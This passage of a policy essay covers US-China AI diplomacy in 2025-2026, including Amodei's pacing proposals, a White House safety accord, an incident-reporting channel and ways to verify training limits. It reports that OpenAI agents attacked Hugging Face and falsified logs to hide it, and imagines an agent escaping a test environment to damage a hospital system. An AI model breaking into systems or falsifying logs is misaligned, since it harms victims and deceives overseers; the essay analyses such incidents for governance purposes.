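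Amodei also said American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, according to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026). If they slowed more, Chinese projects might pull ahead, ignore the dangers and eventually "militarily dominate democracies". He therefore wanted to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible", as quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. He again asked Washington for strict chip controls, including action against smuggling and remote access, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026).

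Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but most estimates based on public models put the American lead at three to seven months. To gain the remaining time, America would have to widen its lead or reach an agreement with China. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hoped for in May would be about enough. Amodei's plan therefore depends heavily on restricting China, even though he also says he needs its cooperation.

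Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted in The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026), asked what cooperation on safety would look like if America also kept computing power from China. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman complained of "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". China Daily, another state newspaper, wrote that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Amodei had written that global pacing would require China's cooperation, but the chip restrictions got more attention in Beijing.

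Stefan Bauschard, who teaches debate, thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control and then assuming that it would obey the Chinese government. This is not quite fair, because Amodei warned both that Chinese projects might lose control of their AI and that they might keep control and use it for conquest. Bauschard is more convincing when he asks what America would have to lead in, and by how much, for the lead to matter in a war.

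In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, deciding how fast the industry moves, because the company was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public. An industry-wide speed limit might help keep the leading company in front. Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators and his later call for legislation partly answer this objection, because they would give other people some power over Anthropic.

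Some Chinese developers justify their work in the same way as American ones. DeepSeek released a new model the day after Amodei's essay appeared, and one of its researchers, Liu Shengyu, wrote that AI would soon match him at his specialty. He reasoned that other companies would develop it anyway if he stopped working, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He also said he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, according to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. American talk of a race makes caution harder to defend in China too. When the Trump administration published its Action Plan in 2025, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai told Sacks that its opening line about a race for "global dominance" had hurt people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

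### Trump's refusal and the White House accord

The day after Amodei published his essay, Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins" and called the efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. On September 26, after meeting Xi in Washington, he said that America was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said the people calling for a slowdown wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". He also didn't want to share technology with China, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

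Zuckerberg had argued that America must not restrict its companies because it might fall behind, and Trump later argued that it must not slow down because it was ahead. If both are right, no change in the size of the lead would justify a slowdown.

Trump did accept some safety measures. On September 29 he and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has no legal force, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company is supposed to:

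- monitor its models during training and use, and make sure that they don't break into other systems
- have an internal team check that these controls work
- hire an outside auditor or evaluator
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of fixing any problems

The demand about breaking into other systems directly addresses what had happened at Hugging Face. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. The accord also doesn't limit how fast companies may improve their models, so Trump could respond to the attacks without slowing AI development. A few days later he was still rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026), although in November he turned toward joint guardrails.

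Amodei went further that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed a federal law with audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. He still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build AI first. But he answered the objection about China more directly than before. According to thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argued that America has other ways to hold China back and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. He also opposed broad pre-emption of state laws. The companies were not giving evaluators the full access they had promised, thezvi reported, because they were protecting their trade secrets.

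### What slowing down alone would cost

How much a safety rule slows a company down depends on what the rule requires. Scott Alexander made the case for modest rules in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in November 2025. He estimated that America had ten times as much computing power as China, which he thought gave it a lead of one to two years, and judged the effect of safety rules on the race "too small to matter". His estimate of the lead looks high compared with tests of actual models, but his conclusion about the rules still seems right for a law like SB 53, which mostly requires companies to produce documents.

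If a law made every company test each finished model for two weeks before release, the American lead would shrink by about two weeks in total, not two weeks per model, because companies could train their next models during the tests. A slowdown in development would reduce the lead further the longer it lasted. If American companies advanced at half their normal speed for a year while Chinese companies kept their usual pace, the lead would shrink by six months, which on most estimates is all or nearly all of it. The argument about China is therefore weak against most of the laws that companies have used it to oppose, and much stronger against a long slowdown by one country.

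Even some people who are very worried about AI accept the second point. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) criticizes the idea that careful companies should stop on their own and hope to raise awareness. He would prefer a global pause lasting decades. If that is impossible, he wants the careful companies to pause together for as long as their joint lead lasts and use the time for safety research with their most advanced AI. He argues that if they stopped earlier, less careful companies would build the dangerous systems anyway. If the nearest of those companies were American, Congress could slow it down without China's agreement.

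### What the public prefers

In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that favors a more cautious approach, asked American voters how the United States should use its advantage in AI. Half wanted it to enforce "safety restrictions and aggressive testing requirements" to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system. Only 23 percent wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage. In another question from the same poll, which TIME published, 75 percent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI.

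The wording helped the cautious side. Few people will say they oppose being careful, and the first question offered a way to both be safe and stop China.

A 2025 Gallup survey had a sponsor with the opposite leaning, Eric Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project. Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. The question did not mention China, though most respondents also thought it important for America to have more advanced AI than other countries. Neither survey measured whether people would accept a Chinese lead in exchange for safety, a choice that Trump and Amodei both say they want to avoid.

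## Government talks on AI risk, 2023 to 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024. By November 2026 their presidents had agreed on a regular dialogue, a channel for reporting incidents and, according to the US government, a human role in military decisions. These agreements do not limit what either country may build, and neither government has publicly explained how they will work. The talks have continued despite new chip restrictions and accusations of theft, but so far neither side has conceded anything it valued.

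### From Bletchley to Lima

In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to study the risks together, but they set no rules. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, agreed that governments should help test new models before release.

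In November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California that their governments would hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology companies. The two governments issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round while Biden was president.

The two countries cooperated more readily at the United Nations in 2024. In March the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July it adopted a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop and use the technology. Each government co-sponsored the other's resolution, which was easy because neither text was binding or covered military AI.

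Agreement on military AI was harder to reach. In September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a plan for its responsible use at a conference in Seoul, but China declined. Two months later in Lima, Xi and Biden affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a point the Seoul plan had also included. Xi may have been more willing to say this to another nuclear power than to sign a long document drafted by countries friendly to the United States. Both governments included the statement in their published accounts of the meeting, so each can at least cite it against the other.

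Trump took office two months later and showed little interest in such statements. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed a general declaration on AI that the United States and Britain refused to sign. A year later, at another conference on military AI in Spain, the United States and China both declined to sign its declaration.

### Beijing and Washington, 2026

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to build a relationship of "strategic stability" and chartered a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. A separate body for AI followed in September.

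On July 24, two days after the White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's model, a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry about Trump's plan to discuss AI with Xi. The ministry evidently remained open to talks despite the accusation, answering that it wanted to carry out the two leaders' "important consensus" on AI (Beijing News, *外交部：愿在人工智能领域落实好中美元首重要共识*, 2026).

American officials were sending mixed signals too. In early September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, 2026). On September 20 he met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks that also covered AI, according to China's state news agency, Xinhua (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Bessent used these talks to press for a channel for AI incidents.

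At the White House on September 24, Xi told Trump that the two countries should use their respective strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other", according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026). He also wanted them to prevent misuse of AI and keep it under human control. In Xinhua's Chinese-language account, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should strengthen their cooperation on it. Two days later, Trump told American reporters that he did not want to share technology with China.

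The White House fact sheet announced a U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" (quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, The Korea Times, 2026). The next exchange was to take place by November. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but did not say which incidents would count or how much each would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

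China's Foreign Ministry confirmed both the dialogue and the channel. It would not adopt Trump's new name for the technology, but said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint. The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, CBS News reported. That memorandum could matter as much as the AI channel, because a commander who sees an unusual cyberattack will not know at first whether an AI caused it.

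### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

On November 10, nine days before the next meeting, Bessent described the plan to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Each country would be able to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Bessent also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

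Six days later, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to rented American chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen on November 19, alongside an Asia-Pacific summit.

The two governments have described the meeting differently. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said they should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The full Chinese account, 杨 and 王's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), adds that Trump named superintelligence, farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. It does not mention military AI or joint rules. The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*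 (2026).

Trump gave the American version in interviews, telling NBC that he and Xi both favored some limits on AI, at least minimal ones. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. Back in Washington on November 20, he told reporters that the problem with superintelligence was that "it may be too super", and that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) notes that he gave no details.

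The same day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi wanted people to take part in "any military decisions that SI makes". He also said AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | The use of nuclear weapons | "Any military decisions", or only "major" actions |
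| What people must do | Keep control | Be involved |
| Who announced it | Both governments | Bessent, in an interview |
| Means of checking | None | None |

The new understanding covers far more than the old one but commits the two governments to less, because people can be involved in a decision without really controlling it. An officer who has five seconds to approve each target on a computer's list is one example. The scope is also unclear. If people must take part in every military decision, the United States would have to change how it defends its ships, because some of their guns can shoot down incoming missiles without anyone approving each shot. If the understanding applies only to major operations, it would allow a drone to choose its own targets once a general had started the war.

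China has not contradicted Bessent, and Xi's sentence about human control is compatible with what Bessent described. But the only American account of the Shenzhen understanding that China could cite is a television interview, and there is no Chinese account for Washington to cite. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week later neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

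The promised November round probably did not take place, if a round means specialists meeting with an agenda. According to Shi and Liu (2026) in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, Bessent's speech suggested that the dialogue was still being set up. Published accounts of the Shenzhen meeting describe a conversation between the presidents but no separate session on AI. The officials whom the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News lists as present worked mainly on trade, finance and foreign policy. The White House may still count its promise as kept, because "the next exchange" could mean the presidents' meeting, as The Korea Times interpreted it.

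Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They will probably focus on tariffs, because the trade truce expires on January 10, 2027. They could also specify what the guardrails require, but nobody has promised a text. A list of the incidents that each side must report would be more useful than another statement about human control.

### How an incident channel would work

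Paul Triolo, who wrote about China's AI plan in 2018, told VOA that before the channel could work, each government would have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and technical staff would have to run the channel. He thinks whether the channel survives a crisis depends on how well it protects sensitive information.

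Suppose an American company is testing how well an AI agent can hack. The agent escapes the test environment, breaks into the network of a hospital in Chengdu and damages the emergency department's admissions system, so ambulances have to go elsewhere.

Beijing would probably find out first, because rules in force since November 2025 give Chinese organizations between one and four hours to report a serious cyber incident. The American company might not know by then. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents had carried out the July attack on Hugging Face, and the agents had falsified logs to try to hide their actions.

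Even a company that knew might not have to tell the federal government. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to state authorities within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model generally counts only if it injures or kills someone, so if the ambulances all reached another hospital in time, the company might decide that it had nothing to report.

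So Chinese investigators would see a hospital in trouble and traffic from an American cloud company. An attack by American intelligence could look the same. Without a channel, Beijing would have to guess, and it might retaliate.

With one, the exchange could go like this:

1. A Chinese duty officer sends the time of the break-in, the internet addresses involved and the damage, and asks whether the United States knows the cause.
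2. American staff get the cloud company to identify the customer, who stops the agent and saves its records.
3. Within hours, the Americans reply that it was an accident and that the agent is no longer running. They list the passwords it stole and the programs it left behind, so that the hospital can clean its network.
4. Over the following days, the company looks for other victims and the Americans pass on what it finds.

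Steps 2 and 3 depend on federal laws that the United States does not yet have. The officials on duty need to be able to demand an answer from a company at any hour.

The threshold for notifying the other country of an AI incident is a matter of judgment. Kyle Chan expects the two countries to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI accident that shuts down a hospital. Triolo thinks an agent gaining unauthorized access could be enough. Under his lower threshold, the United States would have to warn Beijing once an agent had entered the hospital's systems, when the hospital could still remove it before it did any damage. But a low threshold could produce so many notices that nobody reads them carefully. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would quickly refer the worst cases, such as an agent inside a nuclear command system, to the two countries' leaders.

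Secrecy is a problem even in this simple case. To protect other hospitals, China needs to know which software flaw the agent used. But since 2021, Chinese companies have had to report newly found flaws to their government within 48 hours, and American officials suspect that Chinese hackers use the reported flaws. American agencies also sometimes keep flaws for their own hackers. A notice would also show Beijing what an unreleased American model can do, and in the 2013 race model this kind of knowledge can make close rivals more reckless. The two governments could limit this by reporting what an agent did but not how the company built it.

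A government could also abuse the channel by blaming a deliberate attack on a runaway agent. Records from the company would make an honest explanation more believable, but showing them without revealing more secrets would be hard. If a third incident at a Chinese power company were blamed on a runaway agent, Beijing would have good reason to stop believing such explanations.

A channel between governments also needs someone to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The United States and the Soviet Union did better with the centers they opened in 1988 to reduce the risk of nuclear war. These were staffed day and night and sent mostly routine messages, such as notices of missile tests. Regular routine messages keep a channel working, so an AI channel should probably carry some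 too, even if it only reports small incidents once a month.

### China's proposals for the world

Beijing has also tried to lead international AI governance. Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In July 2025, three days after Trump published his plan for winning the AI race, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and China released a Global AI Governance Action Plan. China offered to host the organization's headquarters in Shanghai.

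The Action Plan has 13 points, most of them about spreading AI: computing centers, data, shared standards and help for developing countries. One point covers safety and calls for testing AI risks, setting different rules for different levels of risk, and sharing information about threats. The information sharing resembles the incident channel that Washington agreed to a year later.

The offer appeals to many countries because they have few chips and little say in how Americans build AI. China would gain too, because governments that run Chinese models and follow Chinese standards are likely to keep buying from Chinese companies. A world body could also make American chip restrictions look like a refusal to share. The proposals could still be sincere, but they require very little of China. They set no limit on how capable a model may become and don't cover the Chinese army.

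In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States opposed centralized control of AI by international bodies. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to two to appoint a 40-member scientific panel on AI, with the United States casting one of the two votes against. Trump seems to prefer dealing with Xi alone. This suits the subject fairly well because American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable models, but it leaves everyone else dependent on what the two presidents decide.

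### Meetings of scientists

Scientists from the two countries have been more specific than their governments. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings, Western researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton have met Chinese colleagues including Andrew Yao. All three have won the Turing Award, the highest honor in computing. In Beijing in March 2024, the group agreed on "red lines" that no AI should cross. Among other things, an AI should not copy or improve itself without human approval, help people design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. The agent attacks of 2026 came close to crossing the last of these lines.

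Such meetings can help governments reach agreements later. From 1957, American and Soviet scientists met at the Pugwash conferences, where the Americans argued that missile defenses would drive both sides to build more missiles. Soviet officials had considered such defenses harmless, but in 1972 they signed a treaty limiting them. The scientists were not the only cause, and the change took years. The AI scientists may have less time, and following their advice would cost companies money in a way that banning unbuilt missile defenses did not.

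Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the "low-hanging fruit" is a conversation about how each country sees the risks. The scientists have been having that conversation for three years, so officials could start from the scientists' list.

### What rivals can share safely

Some safety research would also help a rival. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful as a product and as a weapon. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, a 2025 paper by Ben Bucknall and colleagues, considers whether cooperation on safety research would advance dangerous abilities in general, help the rival in particular, expose secrets or give someone a chance to do harm.

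They concluded that joint work on verification and shared protocols looked most suitable. Protocols here are agreed procedures, such as what a company should do when a test finds something alarming. Joint work on evaluations and technical infrastructure seemed riskier. Evaluations carry risk because a good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon, for example, has to contain expert knowledge about such weapons.

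Bessent's plan to exchange best practices for testing could be safe or risky, depending on what the two governments share. They can safely tell each other how long they test a model, who tests it, and what result would stop a release. They should be much more careful about sharing the test questions.

If the United States and China ever agreed to limit AI training, each would want to know that the other was complying. Neither would trust a verification method that the other had designed alone, so it is worth developing one together.

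If the limit for one training run were 10²⁶ operations, a run at that limit would take about 2.9 million chip-days on H100s working at 40 percent of their top speed. That is 32,000 H100s for three months. A site that size uses as much electricity as a small city, so it is difficult to hide. A secret site with 2,000 chips would need four years for the same run.

The margin shrinks as methods improve. If developers learned to get the same result with a third as much computing each year as the year before, after two years the secret site could match the original run in less than six months. The two governments would have to keep agreeing on how far to lower the limit.

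Inspectors would also need to know how many chips exist, where they are and what they are used for. Counting and locating them would mean monitoring the factories, including China's own, and accounting for chips already smuggled.

Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for inspectors to check how a model was trained without taking the model away in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model it was working on, and the developer would keep the full training records. Inspectors would pick some of the fingerprints and have a short stretch of the training repeated on a computer that both sides trusted. If the result did not match, or if a chip held a fingerprint that no declared run could explain, the inspectors would know that something was wrong.

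Nobody has yet built a system of this kind that two hostile governments would trust, and putting one into enough chips would take years. But rivals have solved similar problems before. In the 1990s, American inspectors outside a Russian missile factory X-rayed containers leaving the site. They could see just enough to tell a permitted missile from a banned one that looked similar, without learning the rest of the design.

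### What the Cold War record suggests

Chris McGuire, a former American security official, said the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship between the United States and China allows. In his view, China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. Bessent, by contrast, said the promise of human involvement in military AI had "nothing to do with competition".

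Nearly all arms control has been between rivals, because allies have little need for it. Hostility did not stop the Americans and the Soviets from reaching agreements. They set up their hotline and banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water within a year of nearly going to war over Cuba. In May 1972 President Nixon mined North Vietnam's main harbor while Soviet ships were in it, and less than three weeks later he signed two arms control agreements in Moscow. A chip rule published three days before a summit is a mild provocation by comparison.

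The same history shows how much arms control agreements depend on verification. The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions, which were harder to detect from abroad. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, the Soviet Union offered at most three, and they never settled the difference. In 1972 both countries signed a ban on biological weapons that had no inspections, and the Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history.

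The AI agreements of 2024 and 2026 were relatively easy to make because they didn't require the US or China to give anything up. An incident channel, like a crisis hotline, is useful to both countries even if they distrust each other. On human control, each has to take the other's word, as with the ban on biological weapons. A limit on training would require them to give something up, but it would be much more valuable. It would also be easier to check than the biological weapons ban because the chips are concentrated in large data centers.

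The Cold War is also a warning to the country that is ahead. Around 1970 the United States led in missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target. It did not want to give up this lead, so the 1972 agreements limited missiles but not the number of warheads on them. The Soviets had such missiles within a few years, and theirs were bigger and could carry more warheads. Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated the agreements, later said he wished he had thought through the consequences.
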